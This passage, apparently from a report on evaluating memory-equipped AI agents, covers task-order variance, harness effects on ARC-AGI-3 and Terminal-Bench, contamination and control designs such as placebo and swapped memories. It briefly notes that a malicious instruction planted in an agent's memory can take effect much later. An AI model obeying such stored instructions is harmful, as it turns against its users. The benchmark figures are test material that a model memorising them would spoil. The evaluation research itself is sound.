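5. Publish the score of every run, and calculate the margin of error from the differences between orders, not between tasks.

When only a few runs are possible, using a new task order for each run usually reduces error more than repeating the same order. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports that on ALFWorld, task order contributed a standard deviation of 1.8 points and the model's random output contributed 1.1. At those values, the average of six runs would have a standard error of about 0.9 points with six different orders, but about 1.3 with two orders run three times each, because repeating an order averages out only the model's randomness, which is the smaller source of variation.

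Ye and colleagues spent about $25 on one WebArena run with GPT-5-mini, so six runs with memory and six without would cost about $300, plus the cost of writing and reading the notes. Larger models can cost much more. New studies still omit repeated runs. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn over long sequences of tasks, reports no confidence intervals from repeated runs and treats the differences between agents as descriptive only.

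Tasks that depend on each other's changes to the environment have to stay in sequence unless the evaluator restores the right starting state before each one. Shuffling only within groups of tasks makes scores harder to interpret. In one set-up, Yan and colleagues shuffled the tasks within each of six benchmarks but always ran the benchmarks in the same order. The customer-service tasks therefore always came last, after 250 others, so their scores could reflect either the type of task or the amount of accumulated memory.

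Another design separates learning from testing. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) shuffled the agent's learning tasks, froze the final memory, and tested the agent on the same set of programming problems each time. Because the memory did not change during testing, a test problem's position could not affect the score. Results still varied noticeably with the learning order for an existing method that accepted every proposed change to its memory, but they varied less when a second component could reject changes.

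### What a fixed order can still test

A fixed order is appropriate when the order is part of what the evaluation tests. *SEA-Eval* (2026) uses sequences of five tasks. Some sequences repeat the same task to test whether the agent becomes more efficient, others use similar tasks to test whether the improvement transfers, and others insert unrelated tasks to test whether the agent loses what it learned. Shuffling the tasks within these sequences would invalidate the comparison.

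*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) uses fixed sequences to test whether agents can replace an outdated rule. An agent trades in a simulated market for three episodes, and then the relationship it has learned changes. The study measures whether the agent can adapt within two episodes under the new conditions.

A company may also know the order in which its agent will meet tasks, for instance because it plans to start with simple requests. A test in that order can estimate how well the agent will do at that company, as long as the evaluator repeats the run and does not claim that the result holds for other orders.

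A ranking of memory methods is harder to justify when they have been tested with only one task order. Lin and colleagues gave several methods the same five learning episodes in three different orders, then tested the resulting memories on the same new episodes. SkillOpt, a method that revises a written set of skills, came first in the original order. SkillBoost, a similar method, did poorly in that order but came first when the researchers reversed it. A third method came first in the remaining order.

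## When is memory part of the ability being tested?

Repeating runs in several task orders can make a memory agent's score more reliable, but it does not settle whether the agent should have its memory during the test. Evaluators disagree about this largely because they use scores for different purposes. A developer choosing between two models needs a fair comparison, while a company that plans to run one agent for a year needs to know how the agent will perform with a year of notes.

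### A clean start, the whole system, or both

The case for testing every model from a clean start is that memory can hide which model is better. If one model has better notes or a better search index, its lead may disappear when a developer puts both models in the same product. Vals AI therefore runs all the top models on its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard in one harness, Terminus 2.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, makes a similar argument for its Standard harness in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to keep while it plays a game. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI, a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

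Those who prefer to test the whole system reply that customers rarely use a model on its own. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a feature of its coding product, Codex, that lets the model keep notes when its context fills up and search the earlier text. OpenAI plans to make this the default, so a test without it would measure a set-up that few Codex users have.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's reliability is a property of the whole harness and changes after deployment, even if the model's weights do not. Testing with memory also matters for safety. As Ding and colleagues point out, a malicious instruction stored during one ordinary conversation can take effect much later, and a test that resets the agent after every task would miss it.

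An evaluator who reports scores both with and without memory doesn't have to choose between them. Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* recommends running an agent without memory first, then adding a memory system and comparing the results. ARC Prize now also publishes results from two harnesses that keep information in different ways. Reporting both scores costs more, and people may still quote only the higher one, but it is the most informative option if the evaluator can afford it. The evaluator still has to decide what the memory may contain.

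### What a test on the first day misses

Zhu, Ro and colleagues built a benchmark called AgingBench to measure how agents change with use. In the main experiments, an agent has 50 sessions of conversation, in which the researchers have planted facts and later changed some of them. At ten checkpoints, the agent answers questions about these facts, and a fixed rule scores the answers. The researchers tested ten memory systems and found four kinds of decline:

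| Kind of decline | Cause | One of the worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Rewriting the notes drops details | A system that summarised its history had lost 88% of the facts by the last session |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | A system that searched its full history lost no facts, but its accuracy fell by 37 points |
| Revision | The agent uses an outdated value | One system gave an old value for 87% of the facts that had changed |
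| Maintenance | A change to the agent damages its memory | Swapping one Claude Haiku model for another cost one system a further 64 percentage points of its stored facts |

A test on the first day would have missed all four kinds of decline, because the memory would have been almost empty. It would also be a poor way to choose a memory system, since none of the ten systems did best on every kind.

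A stronger model helped only when the model managed its own notes. In that setup, GPT-4o-mini lost 76% of the facts and the newer GPT-6-luna lost 9%. When the harness searched the full history instead, accuracy fell by 37 points with both models, because neither could use an entry that the search had failed to return.

The researchers generated the conversations, so real use may produce different rates of decline. They also asked for each fact directly, which makes recall easier. Accuracy was lower when the agent had to use the same fact in a task, such as drafting an email to the user's gym.

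AgingBench measures only whether the agent remembers facts, so it could not have detected an agent getting better at its work, as some of the memory agents described earlier did. Its results support the claim that a first-day score may not last, but not that agents usually get worse overall.

### Benchmarks in which remembering is the task

Some benchmarks test memory itself, so removing it would make the test pointless. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a set of more than 700 tasks, each a chain of subtasks in separate sessions. For example, the agent buys a camera in one session and has to choose a compatible lens in the next, without a reminder of which camera it bought. The researchers removed web-search questions that an agent could answer in a single interaction, because those do not require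 long-term memory.

MemoryArena starts every chain with an empty memory. It therefore tests memory within a chain while preventing carryover from one chain to another.

The 2025 models tested did badly. With its full history in the prompt, GPT-5.1-mini completed an average of 16% of the chains across five types of task. It completed 23% with the best retrieval system and 12% with ReasoningBank. The main comparison has no condition without memory, so it shows which memory methods worked better but not how much memory helped.

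The low scores are also not purely a failure of memory, because long chains are hard to complete even when each step usually succeeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79% of the purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the six-item bundles. If each purchase had succeeded independently with a probability of 0.79, it would have completed

0.79⁶ ≈ 0.24,

or 24% of the bundles. Much of the gap between 79% and 12% would therefore exist even if the agent forgot nothing.

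Microsoft designed STATE-Bench to test whether agents improve with experience. Its 450 customer-support, travel and shopping tasks each come with their own database, so an agent can solve them without memory, but memory should help it follow the right procedure more often. Without memory, GPT-5.1 succeeded on all five attempts at about 30% of the travel tasks. Microsoft believes memory can reduce this inconsistency, but its announcement includes no results with memory.

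Anyone who adds memory to STATE-Bench has to decide whether it carries over between the five attempts at a task. If it does, the agent may become more consistent only because it repeats its first successful solution. Deleting anything learned from the same task before each new attempt would prevent this.

### Would the intended use supply the same information?

CAISI's definition of contamination depends on the setting that an evaluation imitates. This suggests that stored information is legitimate if the agent would also have it in the use that the evaluator wants the score to predict. Four examples show how well this criterion works.

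A **project notebook** belongs in a test of an assistant that stays with a project, but not in a test of a newcomer to the code, like the contractor in the earlier example. The notebook also has to match the stage of the project. If the test imitates the assistant's tenth week, notes from the twentieth may describe decisions made after that point.

A **library of past fixes** is legitimate for a programming agent if the company would have had those fixes when the new bug appeared. The fix for the bug under test was written later, so it does not qualify, even if it is in the same library. Checking the date of each fix is therefore more useful than a general rule for or against past fixes.

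A **stored benchmark answer** is usually not part of the ability being tested. A company wants an agent to solve problems that nobody has solved for it yet, and those problems have no answer key. The benchmark score should predict success on those problems, even if a deployed agent could also find the benchmark's answers online.

A developer may spend months **tuning a prompt on the test tasks** and then ship that same prompt. The prompt meets the criterion because the intended use would supply it, but it may suit the test tasks far better than the new tasks customers bring. The criterion should therefore also require that stored information be no better suited to the test than to the tasks in real use.

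Suppose that tuning a prompt raises a score from 60% to 75% on the original tasks but only to 64% on new tasks of the same kind (the numbers are invented). A customer would gain 4 points from the tuning, because the other 11 come from the prompt's fit to the test. For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra instructions similar to part of those in Codex, and it states in a note that it did not optimise them for the test. Evaluators can check such a claim only by using tasks that the developer has not seen.

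### When the same problem does come back

In some workplaces, an agent faces the same problem repeatedly. A help desk may receive the same password question every day, and a good employee would reuse the answer. Reusing a stored answer is then part of the ability being tested, and a test that deleted the answer would underestimate the agent.

The score then depends on how often problems recur. If the agent solves new problems at rate n and repeated ones at rate r, and a share q of its problems are repeats, its overall success rate is

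(1 − q)n + qr.

Suppose that an agent solves 50% of new problems (n) and 95% of repeats (r). At a help desk where 30% of the problems are repeats, it succeeds 63.5% of the time. On a benchmark where 70% are repeats, it scores 81.5%. The memory is legitimate in both, but the benchmark would overstate the agent's success rate at this help desk by 18 percentage points. If the evaluator reports n and r separately, each company can calculate the success rate for its own share of repeats (q).

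The repeats also have to be realistic. A fix that worked last month may fail after a software update, and several of the AgingBench systems that kept every version of a fact often returned an old one. If the answers never change during a test, r will be too high for a workplace where answers change.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two very different scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3. In this benchmark, an agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. Humans can solve all the games.

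In the Standard harness, the model carries forward the notes it chooses to write during a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so the model can continue. The table shows scores by the amount of reasoning the researchers allowed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
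|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores with the adapter and with the Standard harness came from different effort levels, so the 37.2-point gap between them does not isolate the harness's effect. When effort levels matched, the gap ranged from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 at low effort. The model did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

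The adapter's best result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Across the games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). A likely reason is that the model did not have to reconstruct its earlier thinking from notes. ARC Prize changed both features together, so the results do not show which mattered more.

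ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models through the same interface, and the adapter score to show how well a model does with its own company's features. It will publish both scores with clear labels. It does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and gives only the 99.9% score. It says in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to match real use better and that the changes do not specifically target the benchmark. The score is a reasonable basis for predicting how the model will perform for customers who use those settings, but not for comparing it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's results table lists the 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a score that came from the Standard harness according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. When both models use the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's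 lead falls from 92 points to 55.

None of this shows contamination. The adapter preserved the model's own reasoning, and ARC Prize reports no leak of answers. A better harness can raise a score by preserving the model's work, providing better tools or allowing more time.

### How much the harness matters on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also vary widely between harnesses. Rudraraju's *Your Coding Agent Has Amnesia* lists scores for GPT-5.3-Codex in six harnesses, from 64.7% in Terminus 2 to 78.4% in SageAgent. Snorkel AI's and Codesota's copies of the leaderboard, both titled *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, confirm the SageAgent score. The Terminus 2 score is outside Snorkel AI's top-ten list, but Vals AI measured a similar 64.05% for the same model and harness.

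The difference of almost 14 points is unlikely to be due to chance. It is roughly four times the combined margin of error of about 3.5 points, though Rudraraju describes it as an order of magnitude larger than the error bars. Most of the difference comes from a single harness, Terminus 2. Without it, the scores range only from 74.6% to 78.4%.

Faulty tasks may explain part of the differences between harnesses. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. The repairs raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness by 12.1%, the largest gain. Rudraraju had used its original score of 58.0% to show that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models. The repairs weaken that example because the low score partly reflected faulty tasks.

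On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, the gaps are smaller. GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex harness and 78.2% in Terminus 2. Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, a difference that could be due to chance. Rudraraju also cites tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's own simpler harnesses. The effect of a harness varies between models and benchmarks.

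Developers may also have fitted their harnesses to the public tasks. LangChain raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the harness. The gain could come from a general improvement, a better fit to those 89 tasks, or both, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### Estimating the most a system could do

Some evaluators want to know the limit of a system's abilities, particularly when those abilities could be dangerous. A determined attacker would keep notes on failed attempts and choose the best available harness, so a test from a clean start could greatly underestimate the risk. For similar reasons, OpenAI switched off safeguards in some of GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity tests to find the limit of the model's abilities.

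Even when a test allows memory, the agent should not be given the answers. An attacker with a new target would have general techniques and notes on that target, but no published solution. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old software flaws might have affected its cybersecurity results, so it built a second test using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench and 39.0% on the new version. The second score is a safer guide to performance on unfamiliar flaws, though it may be lower because the new flaws were harder to exploit.

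The best score from several harnesses is biased upward. If five harnesses were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score would on average be about 2.3 points too high. Repeating the test with only the winning harness would remove this bias. Even then, the result would not be a true maximum, because an untried harness could do better.

### What a score report should disclose

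Readers can judge these choices only if evaluators describe them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit after finding two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points. The scores came from different harnesses, and the published information was not enough to tell whether they were comparable.

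One study scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older non-agent benchmarks on what they disclosed about the benchmark version, harness, model settings, cost and types of failure. Each item received 0, 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.38 for the agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the others. None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models, and none fully specified its harness.

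Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores show that the harness item, which did not apply to the older benchmarks, raised the average for agents, although they suggest the opposite. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on that item, and without it their overall average would fall to about 0.36. The gap between the agent papers and the older benchmarks comes from weaker disclosure of versions, costs and failures.

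The audit is a small pilot. One person scored all the papers in a single pass, and several decisions were close. The audit covered only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the many later reports of scores on them. A low score means that details were missing, and the experiment may still have been sound.

The checklist itself has no item for memory or resets, so a paper could get full marks without revealing that its agent kept notes from earlier tasks. It asks for an exact identifier of the software environment, but this only tells readers what the environment contained at the start, not whether the evaluator restored it before each episode. A useful report would add the following:

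| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The kind of work that the score should predict, and how often problems recur there |
| Harness | Its version, instructions, tools and limits on time or steps |
| Starting memory | What it contained, where the contents came from and their latest date |
| Persistence | What survived between requests, attempts, tasks and runs |
| Updates during the test | When the agent could write to memory, and whether it received the grader's verdicts |
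| Resets | What the evaluator restored, and when |
| Development | Which tasks the developers used to tune the prompt, tools and memory |
| Results | Scores with and without memory, in the same harness where possible |

A report that says only "memory off" is too vague. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps notes within a game, while in MemoryArena, information must persist across several sessions but not carry over to the next chain. An evaluator could describe either setup as a clean start, so readers need to know which kind of information the harness removed.

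## Which experiments separate retained state from model capability?

The difference between scores with and without memory may not measure only the contribution of memory, because the two conditions may differ in other ways. Memory makes the prompt longer, and stored notes can hold answers as well as lessons. If two models each write their own notes, the "memory on" condition also differs between them. No single comparison can rule out all of these explanations for a difference in scores.

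### State effect, model effect and interaction

Let Y(i, m, s) be the average score that model m would get over many attempts at task i with state s. In the simplest experiment, s is "on" if the agent can use state from earlier episodes and "off" if it cannot. The off condition is the matched persistence control.

The state effect for a model is the mean over all tasks of

Y(i, m, on) − Y(i, m, off).

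The model effect compares two models, A and B, in the same state. It is the mean over all tasks of

Y(i, A, s) − Y(i, B, s).

The interaction is model A's state effect minus model B's. It is zero if memory helps both models equally.

Results from *PAST-Bench* for two models in the same harness, Hermes, show how much the interaction can matter. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| | State off | State on | State effect |
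|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | +0.24 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.13 |
| Model effect (GPT-5.4 minus MiniMax-M2.7) | −0.02 | +0.09 | Interaction: +0.11 |

The models score about the same without retained state, but GPT-5.4 leads by 0.09 with it. An evaluator who published only the scores with retained state would suggest that GPT-5.4 is better at the tasks themselves, when its lead comes from gaining more from earlier episodes. Whether to estimate the difference between the models with or without retained state depends on whether the intended use includes memory.

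### Washout, and why a new conversation is not enough

Testing an agent on the same tasks with and without memory resembles a crossover trial in medicine, in which each patient receives two treatments in random order. Each patient serves as their own comparison, so differences between patients matter less. However, the first drug may still be acting when the second treatment begins, a problem called carryover. Researchers therefore leave a washout period between treatments, long enough for the first drug's effect to disappear.

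Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks without memory and 60% with it. The evaluator runs half of the tasks without memory first and the other half with memory first. In the second half, some notes survive into the supposedly memory-free attempts and raise their success rate to 56%. The average without memory is then 53%, and the effect of memory appears to be 7 points instead of 10.

Reversing the order for half of the tasks made this bias visible but did not remove it. The success rate without memory is 50% when the memory-free condition comes first and 56% when it comes second. If this difference is larger than chance can explain, the evaluator should rely on the first attempts or repeat the test with a better reset.

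Starting a new conversation clears the model's context, but a notes file stays on disk, and the harness can load it into the next prompt. *PAST-Bench* starts every episode in a fresh session so that any improvement must come from something in storage, not from earlier text still in the agent's context. The agent keeps access to the files, notes and history from earlier episodes except in the off condition.

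The memory-off condition must also leave nothing behind. If an agent without access to old notes can still write new ones, a later attempt with memory may benefit from them.

Unlike medical researchers, evaluators can copy an agent and its environment and give each copy a different treatment, so no washout is necessary. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) used this method to test notes that an agent saves within a long task. When the harness first replaced the agent's context, the researchers split the episode into copies that differed only in their notes: the original notes, blank notes, or notes of similar length from another task.

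Blank notes lowered the average success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and notes from the wrong task lowered it by 11.5. The notes' contents therefore mattered, not just the presence of text. But the researchers had trained the model to use such notes, so an agent that had learned to work without them might lose less.

Old state can also lower a score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports that one trained memory component had a success rate of 10.2% when it kept its stored memories across episodes, compared with 18.4% when the researchers cleared them. Two other tests, one of clearing old records and one of carrying memory from attempt to attempt, found no detectable change.

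### How PAST-Bench tests retained state

*PAST-Bench* has 26 scenarios, each an ordered series of seven to nine episodes (204 in total) that tests one of four abilities. In most scenarios, an early "learning" episode gives the agent something to store, and a later "evaluation" episode requires it without repeating it. For example, the agent learns that outside observers must not receive a meeting's original notes. Later, a user asks it to send a note to "the people who should receive it".

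These are the results for GLM-5.1 in the Hermes harness:

| Ability | Scenarios | Episodes | What the agent needs from storage | State off | State on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 5 | 41 | A fact, preference or rule | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Procedural reuse | 8 | 64 | A work routine with several steps | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Information gathering | 6 | 48 | Evidence that the researchers stored in advance | 0.59 | 0.69 |
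| Update | 7 | 51 | A correction that replaces an older value | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Overall | 26 | 204 | | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The model, prompt, tools, grader and random seed stay the same within each pair of conditions. All seven models in the main comparison gained between 0.13 and 0.24 from retained state.

The scenarios also include control episodes, which test other explanations for a gain:

- **No-retention controls** remove the earlier state. If the agent still succeeds, the prompt may be giving away the answer.
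- **Distractor controls** add irrelevant information, or information that only looks similar to what the agent needs.
- **Stale controls** expose outdated memories, to test whether the agent uses them anyway.
- **Wrong-mechanism controls** offer an incorrect skill or the wrong source of evidence.

The researchers accept a gain as evidence of learning from experience only if it exceeds the upper bound that these controls set.

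Completing the task counts for 80% of an episode's score and recovering from tool errors for 20%, while a safety violation reduces the score to zero. An episode without tool errors or violations therefore scores 0.20 even if the agent achieves nothing. Because the scores are not success rates, GLM-5.1's 0.52 without memory does not mean that it solved 52% of the tasks.

The size of the gain also depends on how the tasks were designed. Many evaluation episodes withhold a rule or a list that the agent needs, so an agent without stored state can only guess or decline. This makes the benchmark sensitive to memory, but the gain is weak evidence of how much memory would help in ordinary work, where many requests already contain everything the agent needs. AI agents generated all the scenarios, and three of the researchers checked them.

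### Equal gains from different mechanisms

*PAST-Bench* ran a second comparison using MiniMax-M2.7 in several harnesses. Hermes and nanobot both gained 0.13 from retained state. Hermes improved on all four abilities, while most of nanobot's gain came from update tasks, where its score rose by 0.37, and it did slightly worse on procedural reuse. A third harness, Agent-Zero, scored 0.08 lower with retained state than without it.

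The researchers also used logs and saved files to calculate a mechanism score from 0 to 1. The score estimates whether the agent stored the right information, retrieved it later, replaced outdated entries and avoided storing irrelevant ones. Hermes scored 0.64 and nanobot 0.57. According to the researchers, nanobot showed no consistent pattern of writing information and then reading it back.

The mechanism score is not fully independent evidence, because some of its parts depend on whether the agent's final answer was correct. The difference of 0.07 is also small, and the study gives no margin of error for it.

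The researchers call the comparison of runs with access to stored state on and off "a strong design control rather than a causal proof", and they give a similar warning about the mechanism score. Because they changed only that access, the comparison still shows, with enough repeated runs, that access changed the score. It doesn't show which stored item was responsible, or whether the agent used it as intended. To find out, the researchers suggest deleting, replacing or corrupting individual items.

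A larger state effect does not necessarily mean a better agent. In one experiment, the researchers added a rule that made Hermes check its stored records before acting on tasks that depended on them. The state effect rose from 0.13 to 0.17, the largest of any version they tested, but the score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The effect grew only because the score without memory fell further, from about 0.53 to 0.38. Evaluators therefore need to report both scores as well as the difference.

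### Unguessable tokens in DreamBench-SWE

A memory test is hard to interpret if the agent could succeed by guessing or by recalling its training data. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) avoids both by using random strings that appear only in earlier sessions.

Each of the benchmark's 60 sequences has three programming sessions. In a typical sequence, a reviewer states in the first or second session that all future exports from a module must contain a certain marker. In the third session, the agent must write an export without being given the marker, which is also absent from the files it can read. A hidden test passes only if the agent's code reproduces the marker exactly. A marker of eight random hexadecimal digits would have 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible values.

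Singh ran two studies with GPT-5.5. Each gave every condition three attempts at all 60 sequences. In the second, each condition had its own separate memory store, and these were the results:

| Memory | Passes in 180 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 21 (11.7%) |
| Exact record of earlier events | 82 (45.6%) |
| Singh's own system, with structured notes and exact records | 83 (46.1%) |
| Mem0, a commercial memory service, set to store text literally | 97 (53.9%) |

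All three memory conditions did significantly better than no memory. The agent without memory passed 21 attempts, but 18 of these were on two kinds of sequence that turned out not to require memory. In these, the agent had to avoid acting on a false lesson or on insufficient evidence, and an agent that had never seen the misleading material was unlikely to fail. Those 18 passes therefore don't cast doubt on the secrecy of the tokens. On the 162 attempts at other kinds of sequence, the agent without memory passed only three, or 1.9%.

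The same two kinds of sequence, which make up only six of the 60 sequences in the first study, show how an average can conceal harm. The agent with exact records failed all 18 attempts at these six, while the agent without memory passed all 18. On the other 162 attempts, where the agent needed memory, exact records raised the success rate from 1.9% to 54.9% (89 passes). The average across all attempts shows only a gain of 38 percentage points. Singh does not accept the six sequences as a valid test of whether memory systems help an agent ignore bad evidence.

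The tokens show that information from an earlier session reached the later one. They do not show that the agent learned a skill, because a file containing the right string would produce the same result. A failure does not prove that the memory system lost the token, since the agent may have remembered it and written faulty code. Without memory, the agent passed 79.7% of the preparatory sessions in the first study, just below the 80% minimum Singh had set in advance for treating later failures as failures of memory.

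The study also does not establish which memory system is best. Mem0's lead over the exact record was significant in one secondary analysis (p = 0.03) but not in a stricter one (p = 0.22). In the first study, Mem0 with literal storage had passed only 20 attempts, about the same as with no memory. The 97 passes are therefore evidence about one set-up of Mem0, not about Mem0 in general.

### Placebo memory

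A placebo control gives the agent memory that looks like its retained memory but contains nothing useful for the task. This shows whether the extra text itself changes the score, for instance by distracting the model or making it more careful.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) included such a test. The benchmark has 111 coding tasks, each with a note based on an earlier task in the same project. The researchers gave these notes to five models that had not been used to select them. Three of the models also received a placebo, a short passage about dumplings, the weather and a cat. The table shows the share of successful attempts.

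| Model | No memory | Useful note | Placebo | Note minus no memory | Note minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 63.7% | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% | +2.4 | +3.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | 69.1% | +4.5 | +5.2 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the note appears to give no benefit over no memory but a 3.4-point benefit over the placebo. The first comparison measures the net benefit of adding the note, and the second measures the benefit of its contents. However, none of the differences from the no-memory condition is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the placebo and the notes differed in length.

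The notes had helped far more while the researchers were building the benchmark, raising the success rate of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 43.2% to 78.6%. The researchers had kept only tasks on which a note improved that model's result, and had chosen the best note for each, so lucky attempts inflated the gain. Using new models removed this bias, and the gains were then between 0 and 4.5 points.

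The placebo also casts doubt on one of the study's main conclusions, that the same stored text helps weaker models and harms stronger ones. The evidence includes 64 cases in which a text from an automatic memory system helped one model and harmed another, and in 61 of them the model that gained had fewer successes without memory. But each model had only four attempts per task in each condition. A model that succeeded all four times may have been lucky and will tend to do worse on a repeat, whatever is in its memory, just as a model that failed every time will tend to do better.

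The placebo results fit this explanation. On tasks that the three models in the table had solved in all four attempts without memory, the useful notes led to 51 fewer successes and the placebo, a passage about a cat on a sofa, led to 44 fewer. On the other tasks, the notes added 82 successes and the placebo added 23. The placebo therefore reproduced most of the apparent harm but less than a third of the benefit. A second set of attempts without memory would show how much of the pattern is chance.

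*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) used a memory about houseplants as a placebo when testing which news outlets AI agents cite. Across all six models combined, the placebo caused no detectable change in any of five outcomes. For two individual models, one outcome changed, with p-values of about 0.02. Chance alone would produce one or two p-values below 0.05 among the 30 possible comparisons (six models times five outcomes).

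A placebo can also show how often memory appears to help by luck. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), memory that contained the answer to a question improved the result in 36.0% of cases, compared with 6.8% for matched controls and 9.4% for random pairings of memories and questions. The researchers also planted a unique code in the memory, and the model recovered it in all 22 tests. The model could evidently read the memory, so it may not have found or applied the relevant passage in the 64% of cases where the answer didn't improve the result.

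### Swapping memory between models

When two models each use their own notes, the interaction combines two abilities. One model may write better notes, or it may make better use of whatever notes it has. An evaluator can separate these by giving each model the other's memory:

| | Notes by model A | Notes by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A performs the task | A's ordinary score | Swap |
| Model B performs the task | Swap | B's ordinary score |

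Comparing the columns within a row shows the effect of the notes, and comparing the rows within a column shows the effect of the model when the state is identical.

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) used a larger version of this design, in which three models wrote memories and four answered questions about long conversations. Most of the answering models were more accurate with memory written by GPT-5.6 Luna. A well-written memory therefore also helped models other than the one that wrote it.

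In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped models partway through the shopping, travel and web-search task chains from MemoryArena. One model completed the first part of a chain, and another finished it with the first model's full history in its context. On shopping tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored about 35 points higher with the larger Qwen3.5-27B's history than with its own. In general, weaker models did better when they inherited a stronger model's history, and stronger models did worse when they inherited a weaker model's.

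A stronger model also completes more of the early tasks, so its successor starts from a better position. To control for this, Choi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where both histories had the same successes and failures. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. The second model also adopted some of the first one's habits. For example, Qwen3.5-4B used more detailed search queries after seeing the larger model's.

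When the researchers replaced the history with summaries, these habits transferred less. The summaries raised Qwen3.5-27B's average score from 23.7 to 29.9 when it took over from the smaller model, but lowered the smaller model's score from 28.6 to 14.7 when it took over from Qwen3.5-27B. Losing these habits may not explain the whole drop, because summaries can also omit facts the agent needs.

The experiment tests more than memory, because the second model inherited the first one's purchases and plans as well as its history. Two sets of purchases can differ even when both count as correct. To isolate the effect of the text, an evaluator would have to restore the same environment and change only the notes.

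A swap also needs a control, because almost any change to a model's input can alter its output. *Beyond Success Rate* replaced a robot model's memory with one that recorded either the same fact or a different fact. The same fact changed 13.1% of outcomes and a different fact changed 14.2%, but a tiny numerical change to the original memory also changed 11.9%. The experiment showed that the model was sensitive to interference with its memory, but did not establish that the recorded fact mattered.

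### A ladder of conditions

Several of these controls can form a ladder, in which each condition adds one kind of information. In this invented example, all four kinds of memory have the same length:

| Condition | Success rate | Increase in points | What the increase measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 50% | | |
| Irrelevant memory | 52% | 2 | The presence of extra text |
| Memory from other templates | 56% | 4 | General strategies and knowledge of the environment |
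| Same-template memory with answers removed | 60% | 4 | Procedures for this kind of task |
| Full memory | 65% | 5 | Stored answers |

The ladder splits the 15-point gain into steps of 2, 4, 4 and 5 points. If the evaluation imitates a setting where the agent has general experience and suitable procedures but no stored answers, the relevant score is 60%, and the last 5 points are contamination.

The fourth condition is the hardest to create. Deleting the final answer from a note may still leave it in a command or code. In the study by Yang and colleagues, hospital rules survived cleaning this way. The evaluator should search the edited memory for answers before relying on it.

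The split also depends on the order in which the evaluator adds the information. Some tasks may be solvable with either a procedure or a stored answer, and the evaluator then attributes success on them to whichever was added first. Suppose the evaluator starts again with memory from other templates, which gives a 56% success rate. Adding the answers first raises the rate to 63%, and adding the procedures then raises it to the same 65% as before.

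| Order | Credit for procedures | Credit for answers |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures first | 60 − 56 = 4 | 65 − 60 = 5 |
| Answers first | 65 − 63 = 2 | 63 − 56 = 7 |

On their own, the procedures add 4 points and the answers add 7, but together they add 9 instead of 11. The 2-point difference is the interaction. If it were zero, the procedures and answers would each account for the same number of points whichever was added first. The combined gain can also be larger than the sum of the separate gains, for example if an agent can use a stored answer only when it knows the procedure for entering it.

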